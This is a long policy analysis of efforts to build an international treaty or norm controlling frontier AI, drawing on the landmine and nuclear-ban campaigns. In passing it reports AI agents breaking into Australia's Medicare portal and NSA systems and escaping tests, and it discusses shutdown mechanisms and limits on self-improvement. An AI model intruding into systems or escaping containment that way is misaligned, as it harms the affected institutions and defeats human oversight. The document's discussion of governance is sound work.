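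Dario Amodei told the Security Council in September that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). If he is right, the catastrophic risks make every country an affected state, including the United States.

### Why shared and future harm recruits fewer states

A danger to every country gives no government a particular reason to act first on a treaty. All countries would benefit from a cap that prevented a catastrophe, including those that contributed nothing, so each can hope that others will take on the burden and the quarrel with Washington. Small island states did organise around a future harm, but that harm was the loss of their own land, whereas superintelligence does not threaten any one country more than its neighbours.

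Visible injuries also make the facts harder to dispute. A Laotian farmer who has lost a leg can tell a conference what happened, and an expert can identify the bomb and often the air force that dropped it. Nobody can give such testimony about an AI catastrophe that has not happened. Even the Medicare breach, which did happen, left little trace. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might not have discovered it without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents of this kind. Some governments may be affected states without knowing it.

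An incident also tends to win support for remedies in proportion to its severity. After the breach, Australia set up a task force, began reviewing its computer systems and considered compulsory reporting of AI security incidents. It plans AI safety legislation for 2027. These are sensible responses to a break-in, but a reporting law would still let OpenAI train a model of any size. Campaigners for a cap would have to persuade Australians that a minor breach points to a much larger danger. Some Australians may be open to this argument. A survey taken in August, before the news broke, found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

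### What governments outside the frontier states have asked for

South Africa wanted the General Assembly to issue a statement committing the international community to develop a framework for AI (Whitehead, *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework*, 2026). The presidents of South Africa and Kenya signed the call for control. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should do more than use technology from elsewhere and receive rules they had little part in writing. Ethiopia's foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, chaired an African Union meeting on AI in April. He warned of disinformation, cybercrime and terrorist use, but also called adopting AI a strategic necessity (allAfrica, *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace*, 2026).

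In Latin America, Brazil's President Lula has been the most combative. He accused a few technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and said it would be unforgivable not to take up regulating them, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Yet neither he nor any other Latin American leader is among the first signatories on the list published by the President of Finland. The list is still open to new signatories.

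The leaders of two Asian countries, Singapore and Kazakhstan, signed. South Korea's President Lee Jae Myung, whose country has large chipmakers and AI companies, warned instead that AI's benefits could be unequal. He promised a global AI hub that would bring together international organisations, development banks, companies and universities.

No Pacific island leader was among the first signatories either, but the Pacific Islands Forum endorsed its first collective position on AI in September. Its leaders called for AI that is safe, transparent and under meaningful human oversight. They also want to protect Pacific languages and traditional knowledge, and to narrow inequalities, according to PINA's *Pacific Leaders set AI rules, push stronger digital connectivity* (2026). They plan to consider a regional governance framework in 2027.

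Most of these requests are for a share of the benefits, the skills to judge AI systems and a say in the rules. They are easy to reconcile with limits on dangerous uses and with tests before release. But a government that wants a cap on training would have to explain to Ethiopia or South Korea why the cap would not simply preserve the lead of those who trained their models first.

### Obstacles, and what a coalition could offer

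The hardest obstacle is jurisdiction. A state can generally regulate what happens on its territory and what companies sell there, but Australian inspectors have no authority over a training run in Texas. Even after an agent has done harm in Australia, the government depends partly on the company's voluntary cooperation. The parliamentary inquiry wanted to hear from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but he declined and sent Kwon.

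Anthony Aguirre, head of the US campaign group the Future of Life Institute, thinks governments have more power than they use. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he urged every country to license AI systems, make companies liable for harm and their executives criminally liable, and exclude firms that fail basic safety requirements. Barbados, however, has too small a market to threaten a developer with exclusion. The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch also favours penalties over waiting for a treaty, which it says would take years to negotiate. But its director, Matthias Spielkamp, named the European Union and the United States as the governments that could act now (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

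Liability claims could help a small country more, if other countries enforced them. If an agent emptied accounts at a Barbadian bank, a court in Bridgetown could order its American developer to pay. But if the developer had no property in Barbados, the bank would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment, and that court might refuse. A treaty could require all members to enforce one another's judgments, so that the bank could collect from the developer's assets in Ireland or Japan. This would also give developers a financial reason to test their agents more carefully, though it wouldn't help after a catastrophe that left nobody to sue.

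Dependence on foreign technology makes governments cautious about using even the powers they have. According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies that adopt foreign frontier systems risk having the states that control those systems restrict the service or withhold the best versions, but those that hold back may fall permanently behind economically and militarily. A ministry that keeps its records on an American cloud service has similar reasons to avoid a dispute with the US government. Australia's government is investigating OpenAI while encouraging American AI companies to invest in the country.

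The memo proposes that these countries pool their computing power, energy, staff and data to build competitive frontier models together. This would reduce their dependence but also create another frontier developer for a cap to restrain, and the partners might become less willing to accept a cap after spending billions to catch up.

Guaranteed access would deal with the same fear without adding to the race. Members would accept limits on the most dangerous systems and receive a secure supply of the permitted ones, along with computing power and training for their staff. The ozone treaty made a similar bargain by paying developing countries' costs of giving up harmful chemicals. The signatories of the September call already want stronger oversight that does not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. But no affected state makes the permitted systems, so the offer would have to come from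 members with chips, data centres or good models of their own.

Most governments also have few people who can examine a frontier model. Even Australia, which is rich and has its own AI Safety Institute, did not detect the Medicare breach. Setting up an institute in each Pacific or Caribbean state would make little sense, but a region could share one. The September signatories want countries in all regions to have access to "trusted evaluation". A shared laboratory could test the models that its members' banks and hospitals use and publish findings that no member state would dare to publish alone.

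The laboratory is perhaps the easiest reply to put into practice, because it does not require a confrontation with the United States. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator at the Security Council, but he urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions. The laboratory could test public models as any customer can, but it would need developers' permission to examine unreleased systems, such as the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

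The leverage these countries have left is their votes in the UN General Assembly. Africa's 54 states and the members of the small-island alliance together hold about 85 of the 193 seats, which is close to a majority. They could press the Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what a state must do to prevent AI companies on its territory from harming other countries. The Court's climate opinion would help them, because it held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private firms. But the judges could rely on detailed climate treaties and decades of agreed science, and AI has neither. The climate opinion also took six years from the time students proposed it to the time the Court issued it.

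These states also don't always vote as a bloc. Egypt broke with the rest of Africa over cluster munitions. In September, nine of the 12 Pacific speakers rejected great-power rivalry in their region, up from four a year before, and the president of Naoero (formerly Nauru) said that his country "will not be made to choose". Governments that share this view may support a resolution on AI safety but hesitate over a treaty that the United States or China regards as hostile.

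## Norm entrepreneurs: how a few advocates win over many governments

A government that hesitates over a treaty may change its mind once many others have joined. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) is the best-known account of how advocates persuade those earlier governments. It defines norms as standards of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. In the 1850s, for example, an army that captured the enemy's doctors could treat them as spoils of war. After the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Swiss banker Henry Dunant helped found what became the Red Cross. Its members persuaded commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims, and governments wrote the new norm into the first Geneva Convention.

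### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the spread of a norm into three stages. In the first, norm entrepreneurs such as Dunant persuade a few governments to adopt it first. The entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and language that makes a familiar practice look wrong. At this stage a government rarely adopts the norm unless a strong movement in its own country demands it.

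The second stage begins at a tipping point, after which governments adopt the norm quickly and often without pressure at home. States that have already adopted it praise those that follow and criticise those that refuse. A leader may adopt the norm to look legitimate to voters, to fit in with similar countries or to win other leaders' respect. In the last stage, officials learn the norm in their professional training and follow it out of habit, and nobody debates it.

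Votes for women followed this pattern. Campaigners in the United States met at Seneca Falls in 1848, and by 1930 twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more countries followed in the next twenty years, some without that pressure.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. In 1930, a third was about 20 states. Today it would be about 65, while the leaders of only 20 signed the September call for control.

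Some states matter more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's aim would be harder to achieve without it. Britain and France were critical to a landmine ban because they produced mines. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing. When South Africa under Nelson Mandela supported the landmine ban, it influenced other governments, especially in Africa.

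Norms also tend to spread well when they protect innocent people from bodily harm, especially if the chain from cause to injury is short. Many of the same people campaigned against slavery, for women's suffrage and against alcohol, but the temperance campaign never reached a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink think this may be because drinkers seemed to harm mainly themselves. Norms against drinking grew stronger once people learned that alcohol harms unborn children.

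### Weaknesses of the theory

This account gives an organiser little help in judging whether a campaign is about to tip. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars cannot predict when or where tipping will occur. If scholars can identify the threshold only afterwards, they can find one in almost any success. Most of Finnemore and Sikkink's examples are successes, so they also cannot tell how often a campaign wins over a third of all states and then stalls.

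Critics have also accused Finnemore and Sikkink of circular reasoning. adambrown.info's *Finnemore and Sikkink* objects that the two scholars treat slavery as evidence of a belief in slavery, and then say that the belief made slavery possible. They answer that a norm leaves evidence apart from behaviour, because governments that break it feel obliged to explain themselves. The United States gave reasons for keeping its landmines in Korea, which it would not have needed to do if nobody had thought landmines were wrong.

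### The Ottawa Process on landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, and it stays in the ground after the soldiers have left. Six non-governmental organisations began a campaign to ban these mines in 1992, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. The Red Cross estimated in the mid-1990s that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, and campaigners showed the public photographs of the injuries. The Red Cross also commissioned a study of past wars, which found that these mines had limited military value.

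In Geneva in May 1996, the parties to the convention on inhumane weapons finished reviewing its landmine rules. They tightened the rules but did not ban the mines, although more than 40 states already wanted a ban. Canada therefore invited sympathetic governments to a conference in Ottawa that October.

The delegates in Ottawa agreed on a fairly mild declaration. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then closed the conference by inviting every government to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Maslen and Herby (1998) recount in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that the Red Cross, the UN Secretary-General and the campaigners supported him at once. *The Ottawa Process*, a study of the process's lessons for campaigners, reports that the invitation surprised the governments and that many of their representatives criticised him. Some countries wanted to send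 the matter to the UN's Conference on Disarmament, where a single opponent could have stalled it.

Austria circulated a complete draft of the mine ban treaty within weeks, so governments could start arguing about wording. A core group promoted the treaty between meetings. *Adoption of the Convention*, an official history from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, lists the group's members as Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Germany, Colombia and others joined later.

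| Date | Event | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | End of the Geneva review | More than 40 in favour of a total ban |
| October 1996 | First Ottawa conference | 50 full participants, 24 observers |
| December 1996 | UN General Assembly resolution urging a treaty | 157 in favour, none against, 10 abstentions |
| February 1997 | Vienna meeting on Austria's draft | 111 attended |
| April 1997 | Bonn meeting on verification | 121 attended |
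| June 1997 | Brussels conference | 156 attended, 97 signed a declaration |
| September 1997 | Oslo negotiations | 90 full participants, 32 observers |
| December 1997 | Signing in Ottawa | 121 signed, 3 of them also ratified |

The Oslo figures come from Velin's *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997), and the others from Maslen and Herby. The official history gives 155 votes for the resolution and 154 states at Brussels.

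Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point in May 1997, when 60 states, about a third of the total, supported the ban. The table makes that date look less certain. Five months earlier, 157 states had voted for a treaty, though their votes committed them to nothing. The 97 that signed the Brussels declaration in June committed to more by endorsing the main elements of a ban and the December deadline. Britain and France decided to support the treaty in mid-1997, soon after elections brought new governments to power in both. Their decisions may have helped cause the rush of signatures, but they may have had more to do with the elections than with pressure from other states.

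### How the United States lost its exceptions

The hosts of the Oslo conference made it hard for skeptical governments to weaken the text. Only states that had endorsed the Brussels declaration could vote, and a two-thirds majority could settle any dispute. The United States announced two weeks before the opening that it would take part. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea, to be free to leave the treaty if attacked, and to keep a weapon that scatters anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines. Its negotiators proposed to reclassify these anti-personnel mines as devices that protect the anti-tank mines. According to Velin, another negotiator objected that a new label would not change what they were.

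Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of the American demands. But African governments made up about a third of the participants, enough to block any concession that needed a two-thirds majority, and they stayed united. They included Angola and Mozambique, which were among the most heavily mined countries in the world. Delegates also expected Russia and China to stay out whatever the treaty contained, so weakening it might bring in only the United States.

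Canadian Prime Minister Jean Chrétien telephoned President Clinton late one night to discuss dropping every American demand except the one for a long delay. The campaigners denounced the idea. The United States withdrew on the last working day to avoid a vote it knew it would lose, and the conference adopted the treaty on 18 September.

The negotiators were more flexible about deadlines. Austria's first draft gave states one year to destroy their stocks and five years to clear their land. The final treaty allows four years and ten years, and heavily mined countries can apply for extensions. The negotiators also settled for light verification, after a long dispute between Germany, which wanted real inspections, and Mexico, which at first opposed any. The Red Cross had urged governments not to let this question delay the ban, because states had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had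 no verification.

### What an organiser has to decide

Supporters of the landmine ban presented it as a humanitarian measure. This let them appeal to the public by showing the injuries that mines cause, and it made light verification easier to defend. AI campaigners have no such injuries to show. Light verification would also defeat the purpose of an AI treaty, because a single violator could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

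Advocates can instead describe a technology as a threat to national security, which is more likely to interest presidents and generals. But officials who come to believe in its power may want to keep it for themselves. Miotti reported in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that the head of the US National Security Agency had confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The Trump administration responded with voluntary reviews of new models. It later used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and a weaker version of it, but neither measure stopped American companies from building stronger models.

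An organiser also has to choose between a ban with exceptions and one without. The landmine negotiators allowed none, and the United States, which wanted an exception for Korea, did not join. Granting that exception would have made it harder to refuse Venezuela, which wanted to keep the right to use mines in "exceptional situations". In an AI treaty, an exception for military research could exempt some of the projects that a cap is meant to stop.

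Even a total ban can fail if its definitions leave loopholes. The existing rules on landmines covered those "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. The Red Cross and the campaigners fought to remove "primarily", because a government could claim that a weapon had some other main purpose. Under a ban on superintelligence, a developer could likewise claim that its latest model didn't meet the definition.

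Axworthy's deadline worked because Canada had offered to host the signing, Austria soon had a draft, and other governments arranged meetings along the way. If only 30 states had come back to sign, Canada would have looked foolish, and opponents of a ban could have cited the failure for years. Open-ended talks avoid that risk but may never finish, as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons suggest.

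Campaigners cannot sign a treaty, so at some point they need governments to take the lead. But a government in the lead may bargain away the aim, as Canada perhaps came close to doing in the call to Clinton. The landmine campaigners worked closely with governments but stayed free to criticise them. At least four countries, including Canada and Austria, had a campaigner on their delegation in Oslo. The Red Cross, which does not take sides in politics, could use its network of military officers to reach defence ministries that distrusted activists. Campaigners also got provisions into the treaty that diplomats had left out. None of Austria's three drafts provided for help to survivors, but the final text obliges members to provide it if they are in a position to do so.

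### Four AI campaigns and the governments they reached

More than 200 prominent people, among them Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and what people must never do with them. They gave examples, such as handing AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the choice of red lines to governments. Like Axworthy, they set a deadline, but no country had promised to host a signing. A month before the deadline, no government appears to have opened negotiations in response.

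ControlAI, which Miotti founded, tries to win over national legislators. Miotti wants the United States to outlaw superintelligence at home and to seek an international ban. Countries that joined the ban would use sanctions, export controls or intelligence cooperation against any outsider that tried to build it. In June 2026, he counted more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who were warning of the threat of extinction and calling for binding limits, up to a ban.

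If Finnemore and Sikkink are right that governments need pressure at home in the first stage, parliaments are a sensible place to begin. But neither the British nor the Canadian government appears to have proposed a ban, though Canada signed the voluntary Paris Call in November.

On 24 September 2026, the organisations CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors with little or no human involvement. They published the request as AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). At a UN event that week, the former OpenAI researcher Katarina Slama said that once people no longer take part in developing an AI system, it becomes extremely difficult to ensure that it has the goals they want, according to El Cronista's *UN*. Speakers there also called for inspections and emergency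 shutdown mechanisms.

No government seems to have imposed a limit of this kind. The closest proposal, the waiting period that Amodei outlined for US legislation, comes from a developer.

In October, 463 AI experts from 34 countries made a more modest request, as dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, were among them. The experts want developers to keep models that can carry out cyberattacks off the internet by default. An international body would set standards for connecting such models safely. Developers would have to report every escape to this body, which would eventually publish the reports.

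Officials gave the scientists no more than a polite response. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology at the European Commission, replied that the AI Act already gives enough protection. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was separately discussing an international council on technological stability, according to the Russian article *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями*. Nobody has shown that he took the idea from the scientists.

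Yann LeCun, another pioneer, did not sign. He called the break-ins engineering failures rather than evidence of an existential threat. The signatories partly agree with him. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that they blamed some incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Their request could be easier for governments to accept than a ban, but it would not limit training.

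More than 60 other organisations and experts want a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A sympathetic foreign minister would therefore have to choose among at least five requests, some still vague. The landmine campaigners had one demand, which any government could answer yes or no. Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear and specific norms are more likely to be effective. AI campaigners may be moving towards more specific demands, since CeSIA and The Future Society helped organise the open-ended call of 2025 and a year later singled out recursive self-improvement.

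### How far AI resembles landmines

Supporters of an AI treaty can take some encouragement from the landmine campaign. The countries leading it were mostly small or medium-sized, and the United States rejected their treaty, but they still went from failed talks in Geneva to a signing ceremony in 19 months.

But landmines were cheap, and hardly any government expected to grow rich from them. Many governments expect AI to make them richer, and some, like Canada's, have invested in domestic AI developers. AI companies also have far more money for lobbying than mine manufacturers had.

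The commercial value of AI does give campaigners one advantage. Nick Moës, the head of The Future Society, argued at the September event that training a separate version of a frontier model for each country costs too much, so companies will adopt the strictest standard everywhere. This might spread safety rules for products, but it would not restrain a model that a company trains only for its own use.

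Armed forces will also be slower to give up AI than anti-personnel mines. By 1997 many defence ministries had concluded that they could manage without the mines. The United States walked out of the Oslo negotiations over a weapon that it wanted mainly for one border, and it would presumably fight much harder to keep frontier AI.

The lack of victims is a handicap, but governments have banned a weapon before it had many victims. Maslen and Herby cite the mid-1990s agreement on blinding lasers, and argue that states should not wait for appalling numbers of deaths before they regulate a new weapon. AI campaigners could cite the same agreement, though lasers were an easier case. Anyone can imagine a beam of light that blinds a soldier, and armies lost little by renouncing a weapon they had barely begun to use. With AI, many uncertain steps lie between a training run and a catastrophe, and experts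 disagree about most of them.

AI developers have themselves called for restraint, which has no close parallel in the landmine campaign. Sam Altman told the Security Council in September that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to Associated Press' *Tech Leaders to UN* (2026). Campaigners can usefully quote this warning because it seems to run against his company's interests. But as Aguirre noted, Altman and Amodei asked for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Their companies could meet such rules while continuing to build larger models, and Miotti points out that Altman has also described OpenAI as a superintelligence company before anything else. Campaigners would therefore be unwise to let the developers write the treaty.

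The landmine treaty and the later ban on cluster munitions did some good in every country that joined. A norm against superintelligence could pass its tipping point with the support of 65 governments and still achieve little if the United States and China were not among them.

A widely shared norm can eventually influence states that first rejected it. In 1899 two major powers voted against a ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, but the vast majority of states have since observed it. Such changes can be slow. Some states took decades to ratify the 1925 ban on gas warfare, and many advocates of an AI treaty think superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

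## Moving from a declaration to negotiations

Even a popular norm does not bind governments until states write it into a treaty, and many initiatives end before drafting begins. For instance, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in November 2023. The declaration led to more summits but no treaty talks.

A prime minister can sign a declaration of principles during a week at the UN without asking parliament or deciding which companies will lose money. If she then proposes negotiating a cap on AI training, her trade ministry will ask how Washington might retaliate, her defence ministry will want an exemption, and companies that ignored the declaration will start lobbying.

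To agree on a negotiating mandate, governments also have to settle questions that a declaration can leave open: what the treaty will restrict, whether it will be binding, when and where delegates will meet, and how they will resolve disagreements. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly settled all of these in one resolution. It called a conference in New York the following year to negotiate "a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons", fixed the dates of two sessions, and applied its own voting rules, which allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt the text even if other states objected.

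### Where states can negotiate

| Route | Speed | Legitimacy | Likely text | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus forum | Slow, and often without result | High, because the main powers take part | Weak, unless the main powers want a strong one | Any member |
| Majority vote in the UN General Assembly | Months of talks, after years spent building a majority | High in numbers, lower if the states that matter most stay away | Clear and strict if opponents stay away | No single state |
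| Stand-alone process | One to two years for landmines and cluster munitions | Depends on how many states come | Strict, because the hosts can admit only supporters | No outsider, and no single participant if the rules allow votes |
| G7 or G20 | Quick for a statement, slow for anything more | The G20 covers most of the world's economy but leaves out most states | Political promises that members carry out through national law | In practice, any member |
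| Small club | Quick | Low among outsiders | Detailed, and strict if the members agree | Any founder the others cannot do without |

The Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 after more than a decade of negotiation. The convention allows inspectors to visit suspect sites at short notice. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their own stocks, so neither wanted to block the treaty. Consensus still has a poor reputation among campaigners, partly because the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which also require it, have gone on for twelve years without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A cap on AI training would need the United States and China much as the chemical weapons treaty needed the two Cold War powers. If they ever wanted a cap, a consensus forum might serve them well.

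States can also start with consensus and switch to a vote. In March 2013, at a conference that worked by consensus, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Five days later the treaty's supporters put the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

The G7 has seldom produced treaties, but it has started lasting arrangements. In 1987 its members set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, which consists of a common list of missile parts and a promise to restrict their export. The promise is not legally binding, and each government applies it through its own export licences. Membership has since grown to 35. Governments could control chips for frontier AI in the same way without negotiating a treaty, though any of them could relax its controls at any time.

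Another drawback of the UN is that chip controls would need Taiwan's participation, and Taiwan is not a UN member. It could not vote on a mandate and probably could not sign the resulting treaty. A small club could find a way to include Taiwan, but China would respond angrily.

The Security Council would be faster than any of these routes. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws to keep terrorists from getting weapons of mass destruction, and no parliament had to ratify the order. But the United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions, so it could only extend a deal the two had already made.

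### How a majority started the nuclear ban talks

Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban faced opposition from every government whose weapons they wanted to remove, and the Conference on Disarmament had not negotiated a treaty since 1996. Norway, Mexico and Austria therefore organised conferences on how a nuclear explosion affects people, a subject that was harder for governments to refuse to discuss. Experts there said that no government or aid agency could treat the survivors if even one bomb hit a city. The conferences drew 127 states in Oslo in March 2013, 146 in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, and 158 in Vienna that December. The United States and Britain, which had stayed away from the first two, attended the one in Vienna.

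At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria issued a pledge in its own name to work to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Because it was one country's statement, other governments could endorse it but not weaken or veto it. Within a year, 127 had endorsed what became known as the Humanitarian Pledge.

The General Assembly then set up a working group, open to all states, which met in Geneva in 2016. The nuclear-armed states boycotted it. Many delegates hoped to adopt the group's report by consensus, but Australia demanded a vote, which it lost. The report recommended that negotiations begin in 2017, and the Assembly took up the proposal that autumn.

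| Date | Decision | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | General Assembly resolution based on the Humanitarian Pledge | 139 | 29 | 17 |
| August 2016 | Working group's report | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| October 2016 | Mandate, in the Assembly's committee on disarmament | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| December 2016 | Mandate, in the full Assembly | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| July 2017 | Adoption of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 122 | 1 | 1 |

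Before the October vote, the United States wrote to its NATO allies, urging them to vote against the mandate rather than abstain. All did so except the Netherlands, which abstained. Norway, by then under a different government, voted against the negotiations that its own conference had helped to start, and Finland abstained. Norway and Finland now lead the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and their record on nuclear weapons suggests that a state that sponsors early discussions may not support negotiations that the United States opposes.

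None of the nine nuclear-armed states came to the negotiations in New York. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and its government did so under pressure from parliament. Elayne Whyte Gómez, the Costa Rican ambassador who chaired the conference, circulated a draft in May 2017, and delegates adopted the treaty on 7 July after about four weeks of talks in total. The Netherlands cast the only vote against it because it considered the treaty incompatible with NATO membership. Singapore abstained.

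The mandate came almost four years after the Oslo conference, and negotiators finished the treaty less than seven months later. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, which helps explain why the negotiations were quick and the text strict. Few of the delegations present had weapons or alliances to protect. But the vote did not oblige any of the absent states to dismantle their warheads.

AI campaigners could copy this route if they found the votes. In December 2016, 148 states voted for or against the mandate, so a simple majority required 75 votes and a two-thirds majority required 99. The African states and small island states, with about 85 votes between them, could have formed a simple majority on their own. But a simple majority might not be enough for an AI treaty, because the UN Charter requires two-thirds for recommendations on peace and security, and opponents would probably argue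 that frontier AI belongs in that category.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published their call on 21 September 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Washington. The signatories want three things:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
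2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The word "mandatory" is stronger than it looks, because the signatories addressed it to companies. OpenAI can test its own models, but only a government can compel its competitors to do the same, and the signatories did not promise to pass laws requiring it. The third demand comes closest to a treaty, but governments can explore an institution for years without creating one, and the call does not specify thresholds.

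None of the demands would slow AI development. DCNews, a Romanian news site that drew on Politico's reporting, reported that the signatories did not ask anyone to stop or delay research. A developer could satisfy all three demands and still make its next training run ten times larger. The proposed meetings of states might lead to a pause, but states would meet only after a model had crossed a threshold.

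Published counts of the signatories differ. Finnish President Stubb's office reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The published names match this, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed and the president of the European Commission signed for the Union. DCNews reported 22 states, probably because it counted signatures. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries plus the Commission for the technology site The Next Web (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

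The 20 countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, and DCNews also listed Italy and Poland as absent.

Nine more countries joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. Adding them to Finland's count gives 29, fewer than half of the roughly 65 states needed for a tipping point under Finnemore and Sikkink's theory.

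Stubb and Støre held an online meeting on 28 October to discuss next steps. Leaders from 31 countries took part, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, but attending did not commit them to anything. Experts from interested countries are now supposed to study ways to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Romania's foreign minister offered his country's expertise to working groups on particular subjects.

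Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most practical proposal at that meeting. He suggested that interested countries run a pilot scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents, including near misses. The Independent Singapore reported that airlines and regulators already learn from near misses in this way. If an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and staff caught it before it did damage, officials elsewhere could check whether their own tests had the same weakness. A pilot needs no treaty and could show negotiators what companies will share and what they will withhold, but it would not address limits on training.

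Stubb and Støre also have different ideas about where to take their initiative. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body within the UN modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the subject, because he finds those groups more focused. A country like Kenya, which signed the call but is in the G20 only through the African Union, would have a very different role in an agency open to all UN members than in a compact among 20 large economies.

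### The Paris Call

About 50 politicians, company executives and researchers joined President Emmanuel Macron's meeting on 9 November, many of them by video. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the meeting continued discussions that governments and AI companies had begun at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. It ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security.

The Canadian and Dutch governments have published different lists of who signed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four research or campaign organisations. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later,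 adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI.

The leaders of those three extra countries attended the meeting. They may have signed overnight, since the declaration was open to newcomers, or a Dutch official may have copied the list of participants. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways. Five of the six governments on the Canadian list had signed the September call at its launch, and France was the only newcomer.

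*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. According to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, the list of participants included no official representative of the European Union, which has the strictest AI law of any large market.

The text is more detailed than the September call. The developers promised to have ways of shutting models down "during training and internal use" as well as after release. This matters because the break-ins of 2026 happened before release. Governments, developers and researchers agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They gave particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The governments also promised confidential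 channels for whistleblowers.

Many of these promises contain exceptions. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets a company decline a test it considers excessive. The signatories agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Governments recognised that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but did not say who should pay, so the declaration gives victims no new claim.

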